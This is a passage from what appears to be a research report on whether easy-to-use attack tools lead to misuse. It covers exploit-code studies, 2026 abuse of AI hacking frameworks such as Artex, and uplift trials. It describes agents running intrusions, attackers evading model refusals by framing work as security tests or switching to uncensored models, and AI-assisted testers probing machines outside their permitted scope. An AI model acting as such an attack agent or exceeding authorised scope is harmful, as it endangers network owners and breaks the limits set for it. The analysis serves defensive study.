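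Attacks sometimes begin before exploit code is published. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. His figures imply that attackers were already using about 43% of the 1,624 exploited flaws when the flaws became public. Code that appeared later cannot have caused those first attacks, though it may have helped them spread. News of an attack may also prompt researchers to write and publish an exploit. Kenna's 1.3% includes every flaw with both code and attacks, whichever came first.

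Public code also makes attacks easier to detect. Security products recognise many attacks using rules that describe what the attacks look like, and people who write these rules can work from a published exploit. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 flaws, 37 of which had a published detection rule. For 33 of the 37, exploit code was public before the rule, by a median of 22 days. This order doesn't prove that anyone wrote the rules from the code, but the researchers showed that it is possible by building a program that turns published exploits into rules. Its rules found attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws, although for most of these they only identified suspicious requests that an analyst would have to check.

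Publishing exploit code helps defenders write detection rules, but it also creates detection bias. If attackers use two flaws equally often and only one has a detection rule, the records will show more attacks on that one.

Recording errors can also create a false link between published exploit code and attacks. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first analysis, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually dates on which someone had published an exploit. One data collector had stored every entry from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, as an attack. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws listed as exploited from 5,620 to 3,574. The uncorrected data would have shown a very strong connection between public code and attacks because it recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack.

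### Two attempts to allow for other differences

IriusRisk's *Causal factors analysis of vulnerability exploitation* tries to estimate the effect of public exploit code itself. The company, which sells software for planning secure systems, combined a decade of CVE entries with Exploit-DB and two lists of exploited flaws. It used flaws with and without public code to predict how each flaw would have fared in the other group, then averaged the differences. On this estimate, public code raises the probability of exploitation by 3.4 percentage points, much less than the 17.4-point gap in Kenna's data. But the two figures come from different data, so the adjustment may not account for the whole difference.

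The estimate compares flaws with similar written descriptions, types of weakness, severity and attack complexity. It measures cause and effect only if, among such flaws, the publication of code is unrelated to how much attackers want to exploit them. This is a strong assumption. For example, the comparison does not directly account for how many people use the software, which the descriptions capture only in part, by naming the product. The method also does not correct for attacks being easier to detect once code is public. Both omissions probably make the estimate too high, but it could also be too low if attackers often use code that the databases have missed.

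If attackers would otherwise exploit 1% of flaws, an increase of 3.4 percentage points would more than quadruple the rate. The effect also varied by type of flaw, reaching 16 points for "use after free" flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. IriusRisk calls the analysis preliminary and gives no margins of error, so the analysis is stronger evidence that the effect could be modest than that it is exactly 3.4 points.

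Allodi and Massacci studied how well a severity score, published exploit code or inclusion in a criminal product identifies the flaws that attackers will use. They used a case-control design, which medical researchers had used to link smoking to lung cancer. They compared 1,277 flaws that Symantec had recorded attackers using with random samples of other flaws that had similar technical characteristics.

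In the unmatched data, attackers had exploited 4.08% of the flaws that were in Exploit-DB but not in criminal products, and 2.10% of the flaws in neither, a ratio of about 2, which is far below Kenna's. Exploit-DB also contained only 393 of the 1,277 exploited flaws. With matching, the researchers concluded that fixing flaws because they have public code may reduce risk, but not by much. This finding is about how well public code predicts attacks, and it doesn't show how many attacks would disappear if nobody published exploits.

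Allodi and Massacci's figures for exploit kits are more directly relevant to usability. These kits are ready-made websites that check each visitor's computer for flaws and try to infect it. Allodi and Massacci found 114 flaws in more than 90 kits sold on the black market. Attackers had exploited 76% of them, compared with 4.08% of flaws with only public code. Critics of easy tools would expect this difference, because a kit is much easier to run than a typical published exploit. But sellers choose flaws that they think will earn their customers money, and legitimate researchers have little reason to buy a kit, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to ease of use.

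The two markets are also connected. *Expected Exploitability* (2021), which predicts whether anyone will develop a working exploit for a flaw, cites a 2018 news report that the exploit kit RIG began to include an attack on Internet Explorer after somebody published demonstration code for it. Public code can thus reach unskilled criminals once a skilled one packages it.

### When code comes out before the patch

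Kenna also found that exploitation ran an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch rather than after it. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a summary of the study, says exploitation "starts" that much earlier, but the underlying chart tracks the build-up of all attack activity, not the first attack. The gap widens the longer the researchers follow the flaws. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) reports a gap of 47 days from an earlier analysis of 473 exploited flaws.

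Part of the gap may arise because Kenna measured time from the release of the patch. If attackers start using two flaws 90 days after each becomes public, but one flaw is patched at once and the other after 60 days, attacks begin 90 days after the first patch and 30 days after the second. Flaws whose exploit code comes out before the patch probably include many with slow patches, so some of the 98 days could reflect late patches rather than early code.

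Kenna found no sign that publishing exploit code early makes organisations fix flaws faster, as its supporters hope. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the code came out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Late patches could easily cause a ten-day difference, because Kenna counted from the flaw's publication and organisations can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet. The result is therefore good evidence that early code doesn't make organisations much faster, but weak evidence that it slows them down. It also doesn't show whether public code pushes software makers to write patches sooner, as some exploit developers intend.

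Kenna then asked whether early code merely helps security companies notice attacks sooner. If so, many attacks should be detected as soon as a company releases a detection rule. For 17% of exploited flaws, somebody detected an attack on the day the rule came out, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all recorded activity. Rules also tended to appear later when exploit code came out before the patch. Earlier detection therefore probably explains little of the 98 days. The test is weaker evidence about the comparison between flaws with and without code, because attackers may be using some flaws for which nobody has written a rule.

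### More code in 2025 and 2026

If public code strongly increased the number of flaws that attackers use, a surge in code should bring a surge in exploited flaws. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, counted more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws that became public in 2025, a rise of 16.5% in coverage over the previous year. By the end of 2025, attackers had used about 1% of that year's flaws. But AI-generated code contributed to the increase, and much of it did not work or was fake, so the increase is a poor test of how usable code affects attacks.

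The number of published flaws rose sharply the following year, without a matching rise in exploited ones. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Rapid7, the company behind Metasploit, counted 8,539 serious new flaws in the second quarter, twice as many as a year before, while the number of newly exploited flaws stayed at about 40. These figures cover all published flaws, not only those with exploit code. The exploited share may also have fallen only because more flaws were published.

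Mosk provides a better comparison. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Relative to 26 other large firms outside China, these firms then disclosed about two thirds more flaws in their products, and the number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about the same proportion. The number of their flaws that attackers exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month.

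For these firms, considerably more public code did not detectably increase the number of exploited flaws. Because the numbers are small, Mosk can rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall. The additional flaws were mostly ones that attackers had not been using, and some attacks may come after the three months. His data also measure the number of exploited flaws rather than attacks, so attackers could have hit more victims through the same number of flaws.

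Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that seem most promising. If so, they may substitute some flaws for others when exploit code is published. Suppose a criminal group can exploit ten flaws a month and drops three of them to use public code for three new ones. The code caused the exploitation of the new flaws, but the group still exploits ten. A study that compares flaws one by one, as IriusRisk's does, would count the three new flaws as an effect of publication but could not show that the total had stayed the same.

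### How much published code works

Exploit counts don't distinguish published exploits that a beginner can run from those that an expert has to repair first. Dang and colleagues made the largest attempt to tell them apart. They collected 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 public sources. Such reports show that a flaw is real and usually include code or instructions for triggering it. More than half came from two bug trackers, where people report faults to software developers, so the total greatly exceeds the number of programs that a criminal would find useful. Only 18.5% of the reports named a flaw on the CVE list.

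The researchers checked each report for components a reader needs to understand and reproduce the flaw, such as the affected software version. The average report had 70.3% of them. Only 58% of the reports gave the steps for triggering the flaw, and fewer than 1% explained how to tell whether the attempt had worked.

However, the completeness of a report is a poor measure of how easy an exploit is to use. Reports from Metasploit had only 62% of the components and none described the steps, yet Metasploit is popular with attackers partly because it is so accessible. Its programs carry out the steps, so users need fewer written instructions.

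A better measure is whether people can get the code to work. Dang and colleagues asked security researchers, all with more than three years' experience, to reproduce 150 flaws from the published reports. (The paper gives the number of participants as eight in one place and ten in another.)

| Type of report | Worked as published | Worked after extra effort | Never worked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
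| Runs as code | 34 | 45 | 4 | 83 |
| Needs manual steps | 8 | 31 | 28 | 67 |
| All | 42 (28%) | 76 (51%) | 32 (21%) | 150 |

Reports with runnable code worked as published in 41% of cases, compared with 12% for those that relied on manual steps. They also took less time, averaging 3 hours instead of 5.5, excluding software setup. For about half of the flaws, experts succeeded where a beginner relying on the report alone would probably have failed. Easier tools could make the most difference for these flaws.

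The test may underestimate what attackers can do. Most of the final failures happened because the researchers could not set up the vulnerable software, often since the old version was no longer available. An attacker whose target already runs that version has less need to set it up. Language models helped with 49 of the 76 flaws that took extra effort, by filling in missing details, diagnosing errors or adapting old code. The researchers used versions of GPT-4o, and newer models are much more capable, so incomplete code probably protects software less now.

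Dang and colleagues did not check whether attackers were more likely to exploit the flaws whose code worked, and no published study seems to have tested this directly. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which describes a method for predicting attacks, comes closest. For 25,159 flaws, it recorded whether Exploit-DB had demonstration code and, separately, whether a professional attack framework such as Metasploit included a working exploit. This allows a rough comparison between code packaged for use and code that only demonstrates a flaw. But professionals are more likely to package exploits they expect people to need, so a flaw's attractiveness to attackers would confound this comparison too.

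### What carries over to attacks on models

Kenna's percentages can't simply be applied to machine learning. Calculating them requires a list of individual weaknesses that records which have public attack code and which attackers have used, and nobody keeps such a list for models. A method from an attack toolkit may also need adjusting for each model, which would make it harder to use against thousands of targets at once. But where many people use the same chatbot, one working prompt could spread as easily as an exploit for popular software.

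The findings about timing apply least to machine learning, because they depend on the date of a patch and many weaknesses in models are never completely patched. The finding that far more attacks are published than used is more likely to apply. Most software flaws with public exploit code had no recorded attacks, and Google similarly found that attackers had not taken up published prompt injection research on a large scale. In both cases, counting published attacks would greatly overstate the number that criminals use.

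The exploit figures apply most directly to the ordinary software around models. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers have exploited flaws in AI agents, tools for building models and gateways that pass requests to models. These flaws appear on the CVE list, and developers can usually patch them. An attacker who exploits one may be able to steal a model or change what it does without using adversarial machine learning.

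## Case reports of free AI hacking frameworks in 2026

People use AI hacking frameworks to attack computer networks, not machine learning models, so their misuse is only indirect evidence about whether making attacks on models easy leads to misuse. It is still the clearest recent example of misuse following the release of free, easy-to-use attack software. In the second half of 2026, the FBI, other government agencies and several security companies reported attacks by people using three of these frameworks: Artex, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI.

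### What the frameworks take over from a person

An intruder working by hand has to find a target's exposed machines, test them for weaknesses and, after getting into one, look for passwords to others. Programs such as Metasploit automate individual steps, but a person still has to interpret each result and choose what to try next.

An AI hacking framework leaves most of those choices to AI agents. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by the networking company Cisco's security research team, Talos, explains how this works in Artex. The operator names a target and a goal, and has relatively little to do after that. A planner agent divides the goal into tasks, worker agents carry them out with existing security tools, and the framework records what they find in a shared graph so that later tasks can build on it. Artex doesn't include a language model, so the operator connects it to one, such as Anthropic's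 Claude or a DeepSeek model.

*Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, a report from the cloud security company Wiz, describes Cairn and CyberStrikeAI as similar in design (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026). CyberStrikeAI's makers also advertise human oversight and a replayable record of each test, which professional testers need when they report to a client.

Operators need less knowledge to use these frameworks, because they can state a goal in ordinary language. The frameworks also save time, because the agents can work on many targets at once. Access is less of an obstacle than for many attacks on models, since the agents can start with any machine they can reach over the internet.

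### From release to reported abuse

A developer who used the name Autumn-27 published Artex on GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of November 13. (Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August.) The FBI found malicious use from August onwards. The dates for the other two frameworks are less exact:

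| Framework | Release | Popularity on GitHub | Reported abuse | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artex | July 2026 | 1,500 to 2,000 stars within ten weeks | From August 2026 | October 8, 2026 |
| CyberStrikeAI | Before late September 2026 | Over 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks by October 10 | By October 2026 | Late November 2026 |
| Cairn | Before late November 2026 | Unknown | By November 2026 | Unknown |

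Attackers began abusing Artex no more than two months after its release, and Cisco Talos puts the gap at weeks. Popularity was again a poor guide to misuse, since Artex had about a quarter as many GitHub stars as CyberStrikeAI but appears in most of the best-documented cases.

### The attacks

The FBI's November alert describes campaigns in ten sectors, from finance to health care. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) had described that campaign on October 7 without identifying the attackers.

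The scale of another case is less certain. Attackers compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing computer systems. The FBI's alert says this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream tenants (customers' separate areas on a shared service). But the text of the alert in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to them. The first wording suggests that the attackers could get into thousands of customers' areas, while the second could be true even if every attempt failed.

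The most detailed account is CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). CrowdStrike says a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from October 17. The attackers sometimes left the server that directed their AI agents open to outsiders, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from it.

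Most of the more than 200 organisations reported as ARTEX targets were not confirmed victims. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, and found password guessing and scans at at least twelve others. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also gives nine. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) puts the number of compromised targets at 140 in its headline, which is hard to reconcile with the other reports. Nine may be too low, because investigators can't confirm every break-in, but it is the better-supported figure.

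Those nine break-ins could still have done serious harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East. Bot Mutiny notes that CrowdStrike cites no confirmation from any government or victim.

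Amazon published its own study on the day of the FBI's alert. Greig reports that the study found separate groups with links to China using Artex. In one campaign, attackers stole the keys that give customers access to AI models, then used them to pay for agents that searched for more keys. Another campaign targeted cryptocurrency exchanges and used live fake video to get past identity checks. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on October 30, gives advice on defending against such frameworks. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, reports that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several agents.

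Attackers have also used the other two frameworks, CyberStrikeAI and Cairn. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* traces an intrusion with CyberStrikeAI across four Amazon cloud accounts over 16 days. The intruder's software once sent 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. No person could type that fast, but an ordinary script could send requests at that rate, so speed alone doesn't prove that an AI agent was in charge. The evidence on Cairn is thinner, because McCarthy and Ramati list it among the frameworks that attackers have used but don't say how many attacks involved it.

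In late November, the Swiss and Italian cybersecurity agencies warned of attacks using all three frameworks, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The Italian agency said the frameworks made even attackers "with little structure" effective on a scale that is hard to reach by hand. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the Swiss agency has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

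Agencies and news outlets often repeat the same companies' investigations, so there are fewer independent findings than reports. Those companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe. But several found misuse in their own data, and some recovered the attackers' tools or transcripts. This is much better evidence of the attackers' methods than exists for attacks on models, where no one has tied any of the main recorded cases to a free toolkit.

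### What happened after the withdrawals

Autumn-27 withdrew Artex on October 8, the day after CrowdStrike's report on South Korea, and denied responsibility for crimes others had committed with it. Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later. The FBI found that people could still get the framework from forks and archives, or buy a commercial version called Artex Pro. Attackers have also stolen cloud credentials with AntiFox, which TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* links to the Artex forks.

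Operators control Artex's agents from a web console, which many leave visible to the internet. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 visible consoles between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596, or about 160 a day, first appeared after the withdrawal. The withdrawal did not stop people from installing Artex, but it may not have encouraged them either. News coverage probably attracted both criminals and curious researchers. A user who changed addresses could also have been counted several times.

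Other counts are lower. The FBI cites over 1,600 exposed consoles in early November, and Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* mentions about 4,100 addresses that might host Artex. These numbers don't form a trend, because the researchers counted different things over different periods.

The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and ended the open-source version about two months later because attackers had abused it. The tool's GitHub page had told people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test. ThreatBook said it had permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites, and warned users to question the safety of any copies. The Hacker News reported on November 30 that independent forks were still available. It is too early to tell whether fewer people now attack with CyberStrikeAI.

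ThreatBook could delete only its own copy, whereas a court had let Fortra act against servers running pirated Cobalt Strike.

However, copies may be less attractive than the original. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one copy of Artex carried a backdoor, which in ordinary software is a hidden way for someone else to get into the system. An expert can inspect the code before running it, but a beginner usually can't. If beginners know about the risk, withdrawing a tool might deter them more than it deters experts, though there are no figures to test this.

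### Beginners, or skilled people working faster

Citing other published reports, the FBI says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. If that is right, the frameworks may have created new attackers, as critics of easy tools fear. They may also have helped existing attackers do more.

The best evidence on skill comes from attackers' prompts. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) reports that Cisco Talos collected logs that AI applications such as Claude Code and Cursor had left on attackers' computers. The logs show what people asked the models to do, which investigators of a break-in rarely see. Some attackers used AI to write malicious software, others to expand criminal operations or look for software flaws.

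Talos found that results depended largely on the attacker's existing skill. AI made beginners somewhat more capable. They created malicious programs that worked but had few functions, and they struggled to improve them. Advanced users got sophisticated results from the same kind of assistance.

The logs probably overrepresent careless people, because careful criminals would delete their logs. Talos also published in early August, when attackers were only starting to use Artex. Most of the applications Talos names are general assistants that wait for instructions, and a framework that does its own planning could help beginners more. Talos wrote in November that such frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs, but it did not repeat the prompt analysis for people who use them.

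Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, an attacker used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, according to Arete's summary of an Amazon investigation. The attacker got in through exposed login pages with weak or reused passwords, and had difficulty where owners had installed patches and enforced access controls. So someone with little expertise in writing exploits can use AI to compromise many poorly protected targets. But this attacker was already good at automation, and the campaign took place months before Artex came out.

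The best-known Artex users were not beginners. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, and KIberblick reports that it probably adopted Artex to gain more footholds in less time, not to pursue a new mission. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a human operator directing the agents. In the model of the attacker's choice, Vapor Panda would count as an attacker with or without Artex. Artex probably changed how many organisations the group could attack at once.

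McCarthy and Ramati found many careless operators, some of whom left their consoles open with the default password. The operators' agents also labelled their own work with words such as "pentest" (penetration test). These operators were not necessarily beginners, since Vapor Panda also left its server exposed.

There is therefore good evidence that experienced attackers used these frameworks to work faster, and fair evidence that AI helps less skilled people attack weak targets. The evidence doesn't show how many Artex users would never have attacked anyone without Artex.

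### Better models, stolen computing power and closer attention

Even if all the reported attacks are real, the frameworks may not be the main reason for the increase. Artex relies on an outside model, so its usefulness depends on what that model can do. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable, fairly cheap, and showed no obvious safeguards when users presented the work as a security test. Attackers had little need for models altered to remove refusals, although Talos saw one attacker switch to an uncensored model after another model declined a task.

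Better models and better frameworks can also increase each other's effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 break-ins a month. A better model alone would raise this to 120, the framework alone to 110, and the two together to 300. The framework then adds 10 break-ins a month if attackers have only the old model, but 180 if they have the new one. If the model and the framework come out at about the same time, a before-and-after count can't separate their effects.

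Running the agents also costs money. Trent reports that in one intrusion, Vapor Panda's agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, on planning alone. That would cost $140 at a hypothetical price of $0.10 per million tokens, or $4,200 at $3. Attackers can avoid this cost by using stolen access. Amazon described the use of stolen keys, and SecurityBrief US reports a case in which an intruder entered a victim's cloud account, turned on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware. Cheap or stolen computing power could increase attacks even if the frameworks became no easier to use.

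Investigators are also looking harder. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a December 5 notice that uses the US government's new term for AI, extends the warning from Artex to AI-driven attacks in general. It tells companies that "artex" may appear in file names and in the labels that software sends to websites. An intruder using a private script leaves no such label. Once companies know what to search for, they will identify more Artex attacks even if the number of attacks stays the same, and this detection bias may partly explain why Artex dominates the reports.

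McCarthy and Ramati count twenty more related incidents that companies disclosed in the roughly three weeks before November 23, and say requests to Wiz's incident response team tripled. The requests are better evidence of a real increase, because victims ask for help whatever tool the intruder used. But Wiz benefits when companies worry, and alarming news may also prompt more calls.

AI agents were also running attacks before Artex could have had much influence. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* reports Google's account of attackers who, earlier in the year, used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass credential theft in under six hours. The frameworks probably accelerated a trend that better models had already started. None of these reports compares similar attackers with and without a framework, so how much the frameworks added is unknown.

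### Defenders' use of the same frameworks

Case reports start with an attack, so they leave out people who run a framework on their own network and fix what it finds. ThreatRoundup notes that researchers and authorised testers also operate some of the exposed Artex consoles. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of PentAGI, a similar framework, but a reachable installation doesn't show whether its owner has permission to attack anything.

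There are signs that defenders want automated security tests. ThreatBook presumably bought CyberStrikeAI because it expected companies to want them. In its December notice, the FBI recommends automated testing to find weaknesses before attackers do, reasoning that occasional tests by people only show how well a system resists attacks at human speed. It doesn't recommend any of the three frameworks.

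Researchers have also used a comparable framework with permission. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a team led from Stanford tested its own framework, ARTEMIS, on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, alongside six existing AI agents and ten security professionals. The study shows that organisations can use such software to examine real networks, but it does not show how many use Artex, Cairn or CyberStrikeAI that way.

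Network logs can't easily be used to tell legitimate testers from criminals. A legitimate tester's agents may label their traffic as a penetration test, but criminals' agents do this too, and the FBI warns that attackers may add words such as "authorized". Only the owner of a network knows which tests it approved. The case reports are compatible with attackers running 5% of the 8,427 Artex consoles (about 420) or half of them (more than 4,200).

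## How a study could test whether usability predicts misuse

The reports on Artex and similar frameworks can't show whether usability leads to misuse. To test this, a study would have to measure how easy a tool is to use, compare similar attackers with and without it, and count defensive use as carefully as misuse.

### Measuring ease of use

A study could measure usability most directly by giving a tool to people who have never carried out the attack, setting them a task on a practice system, and recording how many succeed, how long they take and what it costs. Graphical interfaces and good documentation are weaker indicators, and Recorded Future's forecast based on them was mostly wrong.

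Past studies of tools for attacking models have not measured whether ease of use predicts misuse. *Panda or not Panda?* (2023) describes a test of an interactive program that shows what the fast gradient sign method does to images. Participants who knew machine learning but not attacks on it took quizzes and rated the program, so the results show what they learned and whether they liked it, but not whether they could carry out an attack. Kakkad and colleagues had students try to poison a bakery's chatbot within a time limit, but the students had no toolkit. Dang and colleagues recorded whether people could reproduce software flaws and how long they took, but their participants were experts.

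A better test would randomly assign novices to three groups. One would get an easy toolkit, another a harder toolkit that runs the same attack, and the third only the published paper and the internet. The difference in results between the two toolkit groups would measure the effect of usability. Comparing the easy-toolkit group with the third group would show how much the toolkit adds to what people could already do, which is what matters in the model of the attacker's choice.

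AI researchers call this kind of gain uplift. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the word usually means a change in what people can do that results from access to AI. Trials that measure uplift are easy to spoil. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, points out that search engines now include AI, so people in a group without AI may use it unintentionally. They may also use it deliberately after hours, or get tips from participants they know. Prizes make people try harder but also give them a reason to cheat. The standard also recommends that researchers define "novice", since a programmer who has never attacked a model and someone who has never programmed could get very different results from the same toolkit.

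The trial should measure defence too. *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge* (2022) describes a small study in which each participant played both an attacker and a defender of a self-driving car's vision system. The group with an organised catalogue of methods named 39% of the specific attacks and 50% of the specific defences, compared with 3% and 5% for the group without it. Naming a defence is much easier than making it work, but a toolkit trial could similarly ask each novice to attack one model and repair another.

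### What trials with novices have found

The randomised trials of 2025 and 2026 are the best guide to how much an easy-to-use tool can help novices, although they tested AI assistance with attacks on computers and networks rather than toolkits for attacking models.

The largest is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND carried out for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill worked on security challenges, half of them using AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Three of the challenges were complete, multi-step attacks. Most differences in completion between people with and without AI were small enough to be due to chance, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks.

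On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Critics of easy tools would expect novices to benefit most, but the trial was probably too small to show whether they did. If 10% of novices succeed without AI and 28% with it, researchers need about 70 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial divided 157 people by both skill and access to AI, so it probably had fewer novices per group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700 people per group.

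Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed. If AI enables some slow participants to finish, their times raise the AI group's average even though the AI helped them. A fairer measure is the share of all participants, including those who never finish, who have succeeded after one hour, two hours and so on.

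Che, Poveda and colleagues came closer to testing a ready-made tool. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, with either AI-written code or only the internet. With the code, they got 0.88 steps further on average, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 1.71. A separate analysis that combined the results task by task also found a gain, but not a statistically significant one. Among people who worked under both conditions, the weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best ones. Some of that may be chance, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time whatever help they get.

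*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gains. The researchers matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience of security testing, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in the same simulated network, and more severe weaknesses earned more points. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

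| Who attacked the network | Average score | Got into the internal network |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 26.75 | 3 of 20 |
| People with AI | 65.95 | 13 of 20 |
| AI without a person | 76 (one run) | No |

These people were not all beginners, so the trial can't show whether AI turns a beginner into a capable attacker, but it does show that the results depend on the measure. The agent scored higher alone than when working with the average person, but people and AI together did far better at gaining access to the internal network than either did alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends reporting results for people alone, AI alone and the two together.

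In the trial, 15 of the 20 people with AI also tested machines outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 without it. They made 505 such attempts, though four people accounted for 87% of them. The participants had no apparent wish to harm anyone. Easy tools may therefore increase unauthorised activity among well-meaning users, and a study of misuse should record it separately from attacks by people who intend harm.

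Studies without random assignment are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams using AI agents completed more of a contest's challenges than 958 human-only teams, but the teams chose whether to use AI. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that in 2026 students in a long-running security contest took a median of five minutes to solve their first hard challenge. The students and the challenges may have changed over the years along with the AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that one person with no hacking experience solved four of five challenges using an AI hacking framework, but that person was the researcher.

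### Counting misuse and defence

Even a perfect trial would measure only what people can do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) divides the effect of AI on attacks into changes in the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely each attack is to succeed and how much harm it does. Leaving out harm, this gives:

successful attacks = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success

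A trial measures how often attempts succeed, but the number of successful attacks also depends on how many attackers there are and how many attempts each makes. Suppose 100 attackers make five attempts each and succeed 10% of the time, for 50 successful attacks. A tool that doubles the success rate raises the total to 100. If it also attracts 300 new attackers who try as often and succeed at the same rate, the total is 400. If nobody has a reason to attack that kind of model, the total is zero, even if novices do well in the laboratory.

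A study therefore also has to count real attacks. The main outcome should be the number of confirmed incidents, meaning attacks that someone other than the reporter has established were misuse. These should count whether or not the attacker used the toolkit. Two people should classify each case separately, using rules they wrote before seeing the data. The rules should cover disputed cases such as Nightshade.

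On the defensive side, researchers could count authorised audits that used the toolkit, papers that used it in experiments, and fixes that developers trace to something it found. Fixes matter most but are the hardest to count, because companies seldom announce them.

Mosk shows that one study can measure both defence and attack. For the firms with early access to Anthropic's model, he tracked how many flaws they disclosed, how fast they fixed them and how many of those flaws attackers exploited. A researcher who wanted to do the same for attacks on machine learning models would first have to build a comparable record. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to malicious activity, and this would supply part of that record.

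### Prediction and cause

Usability could predict misuse without causing it. As with exploit code, an attack's appeal is a likely confounder, because an appealing attack may attract both toolkit developers and attackers.

Prediction is still useful. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* describes a system that helps companies decide which software flaws to fix first, and the system works equally well whether published code causes attacks or merely accompanies them. To test prediction for attacks on models, a researcher could score the usability of many attack methods today, wait two years, and check whether the easiest ones turned up in more incidents. The scoring has to come first because researchers who know which attacks became common may judge those attacks easier.

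A developer deciding whether to add a simpler interface needs to know whether it would increase misuse. Researchers cannot ethically test this by giving easy tools to randomly chosen criminals, so they have to look for cases where one attack became easier and a similar one did not.

### Comparing two attacks over time

The usual method for this is difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that something affected with the change in a group that it did not:

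effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the yearly incidents of an attack before and after an easy-to-use tool for it appeared, and B₁ and B₂ are those of a comparable attack that gained no such tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that incidents of the first attack rise from 10 to 30 and those of the second from 10 to 22. The second attack's increase of 12 happened without a tool, perhaps because more companies started using chatbots. Subtracting it from the first attack's increase of 20 gives an estimated effect of 8 additional incidents a year. A before-and-after comparison of the first attack alone would have attributed all 20 to the tool.

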